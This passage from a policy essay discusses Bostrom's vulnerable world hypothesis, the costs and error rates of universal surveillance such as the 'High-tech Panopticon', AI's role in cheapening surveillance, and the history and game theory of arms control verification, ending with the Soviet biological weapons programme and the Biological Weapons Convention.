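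Hanson also quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who asked weapons experts how many people one person could kill alone. In The Technium's *Myth of the Lone Villain*, Kelly reports their answer as several hundred, whether with old methods such as fire or new ones such as drones. The September 11 attacks killed about 150 people per hijacker. The bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed between 100,000 and 400,000 people, but the Manhattan Project had employed 130,000. Kelly argues that killing on a large scale takes many helpers, and that the more people a plotter approaches, the more will refuse or try to stop him.

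Schneier (2017), in *Are We Becoming More Moral Faster Than We're Becoming More Dangerous?*, takes the opposite view. He argues that one attacker can do more damage than ever because guns, explosives and malicious software have all become more powerful. This is a reason to expect attacks to become more damaging, but it doesn't show that they have. The Incidental Economist's *Exponential growth in weapons lethality and the possibility of civic life* reports that mass shootings in the United States have become more frequent and deadlier overall. But even the worst of them, in Las Vegas in 2017, killed about 60 people, well within Kelly's range.

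Hanson seems to be right about the past, but it is less clear how much this tells us about the future. The Hiroshima bomb was more than a thousand times as powerful as any bomb before it, and no one could have predicted that from earlier bombs. If physics had allowed Bostrom's easy nukes, the data would have looked reassuring until someone discovered how to make them. Kelly's point about helpers is more useful because it explains why lone killers have been so limited and what would change that, namely a weapon that one person could make at home without help. His argument is a reason to think such a weapon is less likely to appear, but it offers no reassurance once one exists.

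Hanson also thinks it is risky to plan the world's government around unlikely disasters, much as lawyers say that "bad cases make bad law". Other unlikely disasters, such as a permanent tyranny, are reasons for less government, and he sees no good way to weigh them against the ones that are reasons for more. He criticises Bostrom for saying almost nothing about the disadvantages of his remedies.

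### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom's remedy for individuals who cannot be deterred is preventive policing, which means watching people closely enough to stop anyone who starts preparing an attack. His example is the "High-tech Panopticon", named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a guard could see into every cell.

Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. AI software interprets the recordings as they arrive and sends anything suspicious to an official, who can question the wearer, ask for a better view, or send the police or a drone. People may take the tag off only where other sensors can monitor them. The software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until investigators need them, while other people and programs monitor the officials for abuse. Encryption wouldn't protect a plotter, because the cameras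 would record what he typed.

Bostrom chose the Orwellian name deliberately, and he doesn't say whether such a system would be desirable overall. He also mentions milder versions. In one, only people on a list of special concern wear tags. In another, the software sends a suspicious recording, with identities hidden, to 100 randomly chosen citizens, and the authorities see the recording only if at least ten of them think it deserves investigation.

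Bostrom calculates that if the surveillance system cost about $140 per person a year, the whole world could have it for less than 1 per cent of its output. The $140 is an assumption about future prices, not an estimate of what the equipment costs now. For today's 8.3 billion people, the total would be about $1.16 trillion a year, just under 1 per cent of a world output of roughly $120 trillion. In 2019 it would have been about 1.2 per cent at market exchange rates, so his claim held then only if output was adjusted for lower prices in poor countries. Bostrom thinks the system might pay for itself by nearly eliminating many ordinary crimes.

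It would also need many officials. If the software referred each wearer to an official for ten minutes a month, that would take two hours per person a year, which adds up to more than eight million full-time jobs.

### Missed plotters and false alarms

If one person in a million is a plotter, a world of eight billion people has 8,000 of them. A system that stops 99 per cent of them still lets 80 attacks through. If each attack killed a million people, 80 million would die. That is 1 per cent of humanity, well short of the 15 per cent that Bostrom counts as devastation. But if any one attack could kill everybody, the system would have to stop all 8,000 plotters. To have a 90 per cent chance of doing so, it would need a 99.9987 per cent chance of catching each one.

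If the system also wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of innocent people, it will flag 8 million of them alongside 7,920 real plotters, so only about one suspect in a thousand will be guilty. If that error rate applies to each day and the errors are independent, nearly a third of humanity will come under suspicion at least once over a year.

Bostrom expects that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. This system would lock up a thousand innocent people per plotter, so to meet his ratio it could wrongly flag no more than about one innocent person in 10,000.

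A second check would reduce the number of innocent suspects. If officials examined every suspect with a test as accurate as the first, and the two tests made independent errors, 8,000 innocent people and 7,841 plotters would remain, so about half the suspects would be guilty. But the second test would also clear some plotters, raising the number of attacks from 80 to 159. And the errors would probably not be independent, because an eccentric hobbyist who looks dangerous to the software may look dangerous to the official too.

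Finding attackers through surveillance is much easier if few people can use the capability. Software that wrongly flags one person in a thousand would produce ten false alarms if it watched 10,000 specialists. Surveillance is therefore cheapest and least oppressive when few people could attack, which is also when the danger is smallest. If anyone could attack, the police have to watch everyone.

Japan uses an ordinary law to monitor Aum's small successor groups. The Ministry of Justice reports that its security agency has kept them under surveillance since February 2000. Ryall reports that they were still recruiting and raising money 25 years after the subway attack. Three fugitives from the original cult stayed free until 2012, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. This kind of policing can follow known organisations, but it would have no leads on a loner who had never joined one.

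### What surveillance can see

Surveillance cannot stop an attack if no method can detect the preparations for it. The Panopticon can work only if preparations that today's police would miss are visible to closer monitoring, such as a camera around the attacker's neck. Bostrom likewise says its success would depend on how long preparations take, how observable they are, and whether the system can tell them apart from innocent activities.

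Surveillance could probably detect someone building an easy nuke, because they would have to put the glass, metal and battery together by hand. A weapon that looked exactly like a household repair until the last moment would be much harder to catch. Even with a perfect alarm, police would arrive too late if they needed ten minutes and the last recognisable step took five.

Compulsory tags also make it harder for a plotter to hide, because taking off the tag would itself raise an alarm, even if the software could never recognise the weapon. But this works only if everyone wears one. A country of eight million people that refused the tags would contain about eight plotters on average, and plotters from elsewhere would move there. Bostrom concludes that for the worst weapons even one such refusal would be unacceptable, and this is one of his arguments for some form of global government.

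Recordings could also identify an attacker afterwards. This wouldn't deter someone who didn't mind being caught, but it would restore the threat of punishment for everyone else. The Panopticon might therefore deter more attacks than it intercepted.

### The danger from the watchers

One objection is that a government with enough surveillance to stop every plot could also use it to stop any protest. Bostrom acknowledges that despots could use such a system to protect themselves from rebellion, and that people who knew they were always being recorded might stop saying or doing anything unusual.

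*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay written in reply to Bostrom, goes further and argues that the system would make a global catastrophe more likely. Governments have committed the killings that came closest to his definition of devastation. The Mongol conquests may have killed more than a tenth of the world's population, and the Khmer Rouge killed nearly a fifth of Cambodia's. A world surveillance state would have to stay in power to do its job, so it would have reasons to crush dissent, suppress any invention that might strengthen its rivals, and acquire the most dangerous weapons for itself, and nothing in Bostrom's proposal would keep its rulers to their original purpose.

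Readers of *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* defended Bostrom in the comments. One pointed out that he analyses universal surveillance without recommending it overall. Another suggested that strong surveillance might be necessary only for a while and only for certain activities. They also disputed the essay's preferred alternative of developing protective technologies as fast as possible, arguing that an antidote invented at the same time as the weapon doesn't help much if the weapon has to work only once and the antidote has to reach everyone.

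The essay seems to me stronger on the risk that surveillance will be abused than on what to do instead. If vaccines or shields worked, most people would prefer them to a camera around the neck, but no defence can block the capability considered here.

The economist Bryan Caplan worries that a totalitarian world government could last longer than past tyrannies. In an Econlib post (2005), he argued that totalitarian states tend to fail when a new leader loses faith in the system. As long as freer countries exist, a totalitarian state has to let its future leaders learn from them or fall behind, and what they learn undermines their belief. A world government would have no freer countries to compete with or learn from. Caplan added in Econlib (2008) that exaggerated fears of doomsday could become an excuse for creating one, though he had never lost sleep over it.

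Bostrom considers building a surveillance system in advance and leaving most of it switched off, partly because a dangerous discovery might spread within days, while a reliable system would take many years to build. He admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", since a later government could simply switch the system on. But he thinks that building it carefully in calm times might prevent a worse system from being rushed into place during a panic.

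How much risk of tyranny is worth accepting depends on how many people could attack. If 10,000 people could, and the yearly risk of an attack were 1 per cent, a surveillance system with a 2 per cent yearly chance of producing a lasting tyranny would be a bad choice unless the attack would be much worse than the tyranny. If a billion people could attack, accepting almost any risk of tyranny would look better than doing nothing, provided that the system worked.

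### Watching without seeing everything

Bostrom suggests that "structured transparency" could reduce the danger. Several independent bodies would have to agree before anyone could use the surveillance system, and an official would see only the information needed for a particular decision.

One way to do this is to encrypt the recordings and split the key among, say, seven institutions, so that any five of them can open a file together. If each institution had an independent 10 per cent chance of being corrupt, the chance that five or more were corrupt would be about 1 in 5,700. But these risks are not independent, because a single coup could capture all seven institutions.

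Apple planned something similar in 2021. Its software would have compared photographs on customers' phones with a list of known images of child abuse before the customers uploaded them. Split keys would have prevented Apple from looking at anything until about 30 photographs matched, and the company put the chance of wrongly flagging an account at less than one in a trillion a year. Critics objected that a government could order Apple to add other pictures to the list, and Apple dropped the plan in December 2022.

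All such designs have the weakness the critics found, because somebody has to decide what the software looks for, even if encryption controls who sees the recordings. Apple's tiny error rate also wouldn't carry over to the Panopticon, because Apple was looking for copies of known pictures, and a new plot has no original to compare it with.

### What AI has changed

Mass surveillance used to require many people. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, employed about 91,000 to watch a population of 16 million, and had even more informers. At that ratio, watching the whole world would take about 47 million staff. As of 2026, AI models can transcribe speech, describe what happens in a video and search through recordings, tasks that used to make up most of the work.

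A budget of $140 a year is 38 cents a day, or about four thousandths of a cent per image if the software examined one still image every ten seconds. Google's cheapest models could read images for less than that in 2025, although the budget would also have to cover the tags, the network and the police. Computing capacity is a bigger obstacle. At Google's usual rate of 258 tokens per image (tokens are the small units in which models process data), the Panopticon would process more than 400 times as many tokens as Google reported for all its products in October 2025. Simple filters on the tags could greatly reduce that number.

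Software that makes surveillance data inexpensive to analyse may still misjudge who is planning an attack. There have not been thousands of real plots to destroy a city on which to test it, so the share of plotters it would miss would remain largely a guess until the attacks began.

Kelly has updated his essay to consider whether AI could replace the hundreds of helpers a lone killer would otherwise need. He thinks this may become possible, but that society could use the same AI to find and stop the killer. AI companies already look for dangerous requests in their customers' conversations, so a plotter who asks a commercial chatbot for help may give himself away, but the company can't see his requests if he runs a downloaded model on his own computer.

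Kelly's argument about helpers applies to tyrants too. The Stasi depended on tens of thousands of employees, any of whom might have refused an order or talked to a journalist. A government that replaced them with software would no longer face that restraint. In a note, Bostrom similarly imagines a centralised AI police force that could reliably suppress any resistance.

Even perfect surveillance of citizens would not stop governments from attacking one another. Bostrom observes that the bloodiest wars depended on states that were very good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their people. Better surveillance might make arms treaties easier to verify, but he thinks it could just as easily make war between states more likely if they had no reliable way to settle disputes.

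## Agreements to abstain: checking and enforcing them

Governments that fear each other's weapons can promise not to acquire them. Both sides should gain, because weapons are expensive. In 2016 the world spent about 2.2 per cent of its output on armed forces. Yet such agreements are rare. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, can't fully explain this, because a state that wants to prove its honesty can let the other side inspect it. They ask why states so often refuse inspections.

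An agreement would have to ban acquiring the capability as well as using it, because nobody could tell who had broken a ban on use alone.

### When a promise not to arm holds

In Coe and Vaynman's model, states A and B repeatedly divide something they both want. B can try to acquire a new weapon, and A can respond with an attack or an arms build-up of its own. Under a deal, B doesn't try, and A gives B a larger share in return. If A finds out that B has cheated, the deal ends. Suppose there are no inspections, so A has only its own spies and satellites. The deal then holds if and only if

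δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V).

- δ is how much the next period counts compared with this one.
- λ is the chance that B's attempt to arm succeeds within one period.
- τ is the chance that A detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded.
- S is what the deal saves the two sides by sparing them an arms race or a war. It is also the most that A can offer B as a reward.
- k is what one period's attempt costs B.
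- W is B's position once it has the weapon, and V is its position if the deal collapses first.

The right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat. The left-hand side is the reward B expects to lose by cheating, and the bracket is the chance that A finds out.

Suppose δ is 0.9, λ is 0.1, k is 0.05, S is 2 and W − V is 3. The temptation is then 0.22. If A can't detect anything, B's expected loss is only 0.18, so the deal fails. It holds once τ passes about 2.5 per cent per period. (These numbers are invented. The full model ties S to the costs of arming and fighting, which would make it smaller than 2 here. If S is 1, A needs a 16 per cent chance of detection.)

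A can manage with such poor spies because the model assumes that everyone learns of B's success immediately. Coe and Vaynman argue that a newly armed state wants to show off its weapon and demand a better share. That makes sense for a state that wants bargaining power, but someone who wants the capability for an anonymous attack, or just in case, has good reason to keep it secret.

The condition can be adapted to this case. Suppose that B's success stays secret, that B goes on collecting the rewards of the deal, and that owning the weapon is still worth an extra 3. Success no longer gives B away, so the first λ drops out of the bracket:

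δτ(1 − λ)S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V).

If A can't detect anything, the left-hand side is zero, and only the cost of arming can deter B. That cost must be at least 0.27, which is three times what would be enough if success became known and far more than a weapon made from household goods would cost.

Speed matters too. The table gives the chance of detection that A needs in each period, with the other numbers unchanged:

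| Chance that B succeeds within one period | If success becomes known | If success stays secret |
|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 2.5% | 14% |
| **20%** | 9% | 34% |
| **50%** | 44% | even 100% is too little |
| **70%** | even 100% is too little | even 100% is too little |

When B can arm quickly, A has little time to catch it before it finishes. Coe and Vaynman keep λ small by assuming short periods, so that A can always react before B has got far. That assumption is reasonable for a nuclear programme that takes years, but not for a weapon that someone can put together in an afternoon.

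Cheating in secret may be less tempting than the model suggests, because W − V is mostly bargaining power, which a secret weapon doesn't provide. If owning the weapon secretly were worth only an extra 0.5, the temptation in the first example would be slightly below zero, and B would keep its promise even with nobody watching. An unmonitored agreement could therefore work among actors who see little use for the capability, though these actors have the least need for one.

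### What inspectors see besides weapons

If B lets inspectors in, A is more likely to detect an attempt. Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspections had no other effect, the two sides could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. Enough access would make A certain to detect cheating, and the deal would leave neither side more exposed than before. The proof depends on some level of access making detection certain, but no such level exists for an undetectable weapon.

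Inspections for ordinary weapons are difficult to agree on because they reveal other things too. Someone who checks a base for banned missiles also learns how to attack the base. Suppose A needs a 30 per cent chance of detecting an attempt, but any access that gives it more than a 20 per cent chance also reveals so much about B's defences that A would do better to attack. Then no level of inspection suits both sides. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency-security trade-off.

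The problem is worst for weapons that are small, quick to make and similar to civilian goods, and for states that keep their other secrets in the same places. Inspectors checking a ban on producing plutonium or highly enriched uranium have to visit a few large plants, but checking a ban on turning that material into bombs would take them to many military bases, where the work looks like testing ordinary explosives.

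**Iraq** is the most severe example of the trade-off. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted proof that Saddam Hussein had given up nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but American intelligence couldn't provide it. Iraq had hidden the extent of its nuclear programme before the war, and outsiders learned of much of its biological programme only because Saddam's son-in-law defected. Inspectors therefore needed access to almost everywhere, including the presidential palaces and the offices of the Special Security Organisation, which had hidden the weapons programmes.

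But Saddam lived in the palaces, and the same organisation protected him. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact people who were plotting a coup. In recordings captured after the 2003 invasion, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Most of the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites connected with his safety. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt.

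Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and there would have been no war. The second claim is less convincing than the first. Inspectors returned in November 2002, entered presidential palaces and reported no sign of a revived nuclear programme, but the United States still invaded the following March.

**Between the world wars**, the great powers limited their largest warships in treaties signed in Washington in 1922 and London in 1930. Neither treaty provided for inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident that it would soon hear of a new one "from one source or another".

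Armies and air forces were harder to check. Conscripts could go home and come back, and a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. Allied inspectors had monitored such things in defeated Germany, so the great powers knew it was possible. Britain refused to accept the same inspections because they would reveal that its stocks of war material had run dangerously low, and France would then stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. The United States worried about what Japan might learn of its defences in the Philippines.

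Even at sea, espionage worked less well than the Admiralty expected, because spies could count battleships but could not determine their tonnage. *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (Dodge, 2026) recounts how Germany, which had a separate naval agreement with Britain, announced the battleship *Bismarck* at 35,000 tons and built it at 41,700. The cruiser *Admiral Hipper* was 45 per cent over its official 10,000 tons. The British began to realise the extent of the deception only after they sank the *Bismarck* and questioned the survivors.

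Errors of that size are tolerable when an agreement allows each side a large fleet. Coe and Vaynman similarly argue that a limit of one hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because one hidden bomb matters much less when a hundred are allowed. An agreement on the capability would have to set the limit at zero.

The superpowers argued about inspections throughout the Cold War. A 1951 CIA report noted that more thorough inspections would leave less room for Soviet concealment but give away more American secrets. In early 1963, as Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative*, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, and Washington wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but they set neither number; both were political judgements about how much doubt to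 accept. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 shows how negotiators can reduce the trade-off. It banned a class of missiles on mobile launchers, which could move at night and avoid detection by satellites. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it couldn't accept them because Soviet inspectors would have gained access to its most sensitive factories. It later proposed access to a single missile plant, with a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others. Soviet political leaders had decided that their generals objected to inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

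These three arms races are important cases because they account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. But we can't infer from that share how much of the spending the trade-off caused, because rivals who hoped to win the race might have refused a deal even if inspections had been harmless.

### Which technologies states have managed to limit

A broader study allows some comparison. Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), examined 24 military technologies. Because some of these changed a great deal over time, the study divides them into 29 episodes. It classifies each episode in two ways. *Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses. *Integration* is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, and therefore how many other secrets an inspector might learn. The table shows how many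 episodes in each group produced an agreement of some kind:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | 2 of 2 (such as long-range rockets since 1970) | 16 of 16 (such as warships and tanks) |
| **Hard to distinguish** | 3 of 6 (such as nuclear technology) | 1 of 5 (such as cyber weapons and recent drones) |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right-hand group the "dead zone". Checking these technologies requires intrusive inspections, which would reveal too much. The only agreement covering this group is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification system.

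Space technology moved into the dead zone. In the 1960s American intelligence could easily tell a scientific satellite from a weapon, and the superpowers agreed to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit without arranging inspections. By the late 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. When the two sides discussed banning anti-satellite weapons, Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the Space Shuttle, which the Americans considered civilian. Three rounds of talks failed between 1978 and 1989. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify, and that the information disclosed by inspections could pose an unacceptable risk.

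Long-range missiles, by contrast, became easier to distinguish from space rockets. In 1964 the Soviet Union launched its satellites and its missiles with the same boosters from similar pads, and talks on freezing missile numbers failed. By the early 1970s missiles stood in underground silos and space rockets looked different from them, and the first agreement to limit strategic arms needed no inspectors. Coe and Vaynman credit better reconnaissance satellites for the agreement, while Vaynman and Volpe credit the change in the rockets. Both probably helped, since satellite photographs can verify a limit on missiles only if they show which rockets are missiles.

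Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, because the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. The technology has few other uses, though, so inspectors learn little about the rest of a country's forces. In 1967 West German officials worried that inspectors might steal industrial secrets from their nuclear plants, but they raised no wider military objection.

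Distinguishability seems to matter more than integration. All 18 episodes with easily distinguished technologies produced an agreement, compared with only 4 of the other 11, although the victors of a war imposed three of the 18 agreements. The numbers are small, and Vaynman and Volpe classified the technologies using their own judgment. Some failures, such as the lack of a treaty banning motor vehicles, may also have had causes unrelated to inspections.

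The capability would be well inside the dead zone. If its ingredients were glass, metal and batteries, they would have more uses than almost anything in the study, and preparations for an attack would look like ordinary activity. Inspectors would have to enter every home, workshop and barracks, which would also expose all of the country's other secrets.

Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall into the dead zone too. Daley is a little more hopeful about one part of the problem, the training of the largest models, because it requires thousands of chips and a lot of electricity in buildings that are hard to hide. But he warns that better tools for analysing data can make agreement harder, because they help spies as well as inspectors. A harmless-looking record of when chips were out of service could reveal how reliable a country's computing is. A state that knows this will hand over less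 data, which will make its rival more doubtful and lead it to ask for more access.

### Uncertain enemies and the end of New START

States sometimes accept heavy monitoring and sometimes settle for almost none. In *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, making them only slightly more common than wars between states. Vaynman argues that political upheaval inside a country makes agreements more likely because its rivals become less sure what to expect from it.

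This can happen in two ways. Governments that trust each other may have relied on an informal understanding. When one of them changes leaders, the other hedges by putting the understanding in writing, with light monitoring such as an exchange of reports. In the second case, the governments had not negotiated because each was sure the other would cheat. If a rival who seemed 90 per cent likely to cheat now seems only 60 per cent likely to, a deal becomes worth the risk, but only with intrusive monitoring in case the old suspicion was right. In September 1987, three months before the INF Treaty, President Reagan's advisers met him in a Miami hotel room and argued about whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate. Soviet officials had been studying how much scandal and a lost election had weakened Reagan.

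If this is right, enemies don't have to trust each other before they negotiate. But they do have to rely on intrusive monitoring, which could not reveal an undetectable weapon. That would leave only hedging as a way to deal with the capability, and hedging is for governments that already expect restraint from each other.

Effective monitoring doesn't guarantee that a treaty will last, either. The New START treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and allowed each to inspect the other up to 18 times a year. The missiles, submarines and bombers it covered were mostly large and familiar, and both countries had decades of practice in counting them. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, during its war in Ukraine. The weapons were no harder to count than before, but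 the two governments had fallen out over other issues. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and no treaty now limits the two largest nuclear arsenals.

### What happens after detection

Most debate about arms control is about how to catch cheats. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), Fred Iklé pointed out that a government that expects to be caught may still cheat if it thinks the consequences will be mild. He used the title "After Detection—What?" for an article on this problem the following year.

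Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, describes Iklé's distinction between measures that only restore the military balance and measures that punish the violator. Restoring the balance is a weak deterrent, since a violator gains if undetected and is no worse off than before if caught. Suppose that successful cheating is worth 10 units and that the chance of detection is 90 per cent. If the injured side only restores the balance, cheating has an expected value of 1 unit. To make cheating unprofitable, the punishment must leave a caught violator more than about 1.1 units worse off than before.

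Iklé wrote that governments that intend to punish violations must be ready to make a "double sacrifice" by spending more on defence and risking a sharper arms race. He expected little help from world opinion because people soon forget.

The temptation to leave punishment to others grows with the number of members. Suppose a member who punishes a violator loses 2 units, and every member, including the punisher, gains 5 if anyone punishes. A lone member would punish. With two members, each may hope the other will act. If each holds back just often enough that acting and waiting are equally good choices, the violation goes unpunished 16 per cent of the time. With ten members, it goes unpunished 36 per cent of the time, although punishment would benefit five times as many members.

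Real governments also differ in how much a violation threatens them. Roberts observes that Middle Eastern states showed little interest in North Korea's nuclear programme, and East Asian states showed little in Iraq's. Doubtful evidence gives governments an excuse not to act. The United States failed to convince many of its allies that the Soviet Union had used chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, or that a factory it bombed in Sudan in 1998 had made weapons. Some of those allies probably found it easier to dispute the evidence than to help punish the accused. In 2001, Roberts found few cases in which a determined violator had returned to compliance without a change of regime.

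A government that discovers a violation may even prefer not to mention it. Carnegie and Carson's *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* models a state that monitors the rules and can choose to obscure a breach. One reason to do so is that news of cheating may make other states less willing to comply, and another is that publishing the evidence may reveal how the state obtained it.

Dodge's less flattering explanation, in a study from a hawkish American think tank, is that politicians who have presented a treaty as a triumph don't want to tell voters it has failed. The British official who said that the main safeguard against an oversized *Bismarck* was the "good faith of the signatories" had helped to negotiate the naval agreement with Germany. The United States discovered a large Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk in 1983 but took two years to declare it a violation of the treaty limiting missile defences.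 The Soviet Union admitted the violation only in 1989, after its politics had changed. In 2014 the State Department accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty, but the United States stayed in the treaty until 2019. Roberts quotes an American defence secretary who called the commission that handled such complaints "a diplomatic carpet under which Soviet violations have been continuously swept".

Dodge concludes that the United States would probably be safer without the kind of arms control it has usually practised. Her examples show that governments are slow to admit violations, but the treaties may still have been worthwhile. The two sides destroyed almost 2,700 missiles under the INF Treaty before it broke down. It may be sensible for a government to tolerate one illegal radar if doing so keeps hundreds of missiles out of service.

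That defence of patience wouldn't apply to the capability, because one violation might destroy a country. Punishing a violator that already had the capability would also be extremely dangerous, because the violator could kill the punisher's people anonymously. The punisher might instead try to restore the balance, the milder of Iklé's two responses, but it would have to acquire the capability too, which would end the agreement and add another owner.

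## The record of treaties banning weapons that are easy to hide

Biological and chemical weapons are the banned weapons most like the capability. A state can prepare them in buildings that pass for vaccine plants or pesticide factories. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, notes that restrictions on breweries were even considered in early attempts at a biological ban, because brewing equipment can also produce biological weapons. But masks and vaccines can block some attacks, very few private groups have managed to make such weapons, and an army under gas attack usually knows who its enemy is. A ban on the capability would therefore probably be harder to keep than these bans have been.

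### The Biological Weapons Convention

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opened the Biological Weapons Convention for signature in 1972, and it came into force in 1975. Its nearly 190 members promise not to develop, make, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological weapons, and to destroy any they have. The convention's text does not itself ban their use, which the Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already prohibited.

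CBW Events' *The BWC Working Group* (2026) explains that members of the Biological Weapons Convention may not hold anything relevant to biological weapons unless they have a permitted purpose for it, and the type and quantity must fit that purpose. The convention uses this "general purpose criterion" instead of a list of forbidden germs, so the ban covers even pathogens that nobody has discovered yet. The criterion also makes violations hard to prove. An investigator who finds anthrax in a laboratory freezer still has to find out why it is there, because vaccine developers need anthrax too.

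The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, so a member that suspects another can only ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. Only Russia has made a formal complaint, accusing the United States in 2022 of running a biological weapons programme in Ukraine, and only China voted with it for an investigation. Members also agreed in 1986 to exchange yearly reports on their laboratories and disease outbreaks, but in most years fewer than half have done so.

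### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union helped write the convention and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme. Soon after signing, it founded Biopreparat, an organisation that supposedly made drugs and vaccines for civilians, as a cover for weapons work. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, later estimated that the whole programme employed about 60,000 people at its height.

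The clearest outward sign of the Soviet biological weapons program was an accident in April 1979, when anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals with a military microbiology laboratory. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States made its suspicions public in March 1980 but couldn't prove them. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had advised the American government on biological weapons, found the Soviet explanation plausible for years.

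Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had hidden tissue samples and notes from the KGB. The samples showed that the victims had inhaled the bacteria rather than eaten them in bad meat. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson led a team to the city to find out where the victims had been infected. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the laboratory, and livestock had died further along the same line. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction shortly before people fell ill. The team published its findings in 1994, fifteen years after the outbreak.

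By then, insiders had revealed much more. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989, and Alibek went to the United States in 1992. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme early in 1992 and ordered it to stop that April. He had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk at the time of the outbreak, and in May he told a newspaper that the military had caused it. Russia then agreed to exchange visits with Britain and the United States, but the visits tapered off and ended within a few years, and foreign inspectors never got into the Russian military laboratories.

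Alibek wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. He changed his mind only in December 1991, when he toured abandoned American facilities. The United States had given up its weapons but had no way to convince Soviet officials of this, so its compliance did little to persuade them to comply. They may also have had other motives for cheating, but fear of American cheating gave them an excuse.

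The first senior insider to defect from the Soviet programme did so 17 years after the treaty was signed. If the programme employed 30,000 people on average over that time, there were about half a million person-years of work before the first such defection. At that rate, a programme with 50 employees would keep its secret for about 10,000 years on average. (Leaving the Soviet Union was unusually hard, so a small programme elsewhere might not stay secret as long.) A lone owner of the capability would have no colleagues who could defect.

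The Soviet Union faced very few consequences for its deception. The American and British governments mostly pressed it in private, because they wanted its cooperation on other matters. Later the United States paid to dismantle a former Soviet anthrax factory in Kazakhstan and to give weapons scientists other work.

### Other programmes and false alarms

Iraq signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 but didn't ratify it until 1991, when its defeat in the Gulf War forced it to. By then it had made biological weapons, and it lied about them to UN inspectors for four years. The inspectors noticed that it had imported far more laboratory supplies than its hospitals could use, and in July 1995 Iraq admitted having made biological agents. It admitted putting them into weapons only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected the following month. The case shows that inspectors can uncover a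 biological programme, but these inspectors had powers that only a defeated country would accept.

**South Africa** became a full member in 1975, and its army started a secret programme called Project Coast in the early 1980s. The programme was much smaller than the Soviet one and seems to have aimed mainly at poisoning individual opponents of the government. The public learned the details in 1998, after apartheid had ended, at hearings of the Truth and Reconciliation Commission.

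The American government believes that Russia and North Korea have offensive biological programmes. Both deny it, and outsiders can't check. Some past American accusations were wrong. In 1981 the United States accused the Soviet Union of supplying a toxic "yellow rain" to its allies in Southeast Asia, but Meselson and other scientists found that the yellow spots were bee droppings. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq partly because it expected to find biological weapons, but Iraq had none. Without a trusted way to check, a government may miss even the largest programme in history, or go to war over one that no longer exists.

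### The verification protocol and the talks of 2026

In 1995 members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol that would add compulsory declarations, routine visits and investigations on request. By 2001 the chairman had a full draft of about 200 pages. That July the United States rejected it, arguing that the visits would not catch a country determined to cheat but would expose American defence work and drug companies' commercial secrets. This was another example of the transparency-security trade-off, this time involving trade secrets as well as military ones.

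The American argument is stronger for a small programme than for a large one. In January 1991 British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites. Their hosts misled them and kept them out of some rooms, but the experts still left convinced that the Soviet Union was developing weapons. A few visits in the 1970s might have raised the alarm much earlier, though inspectors would probably not have found a laboratory with a dozen staff.

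The United States seemed to change its position in September 2025, when President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Fluegel (2025), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, called the declaration unexpected. According to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a sceptical account by a long-time observer of the talks, Trump spent less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech on the subject, and no official plan followed.

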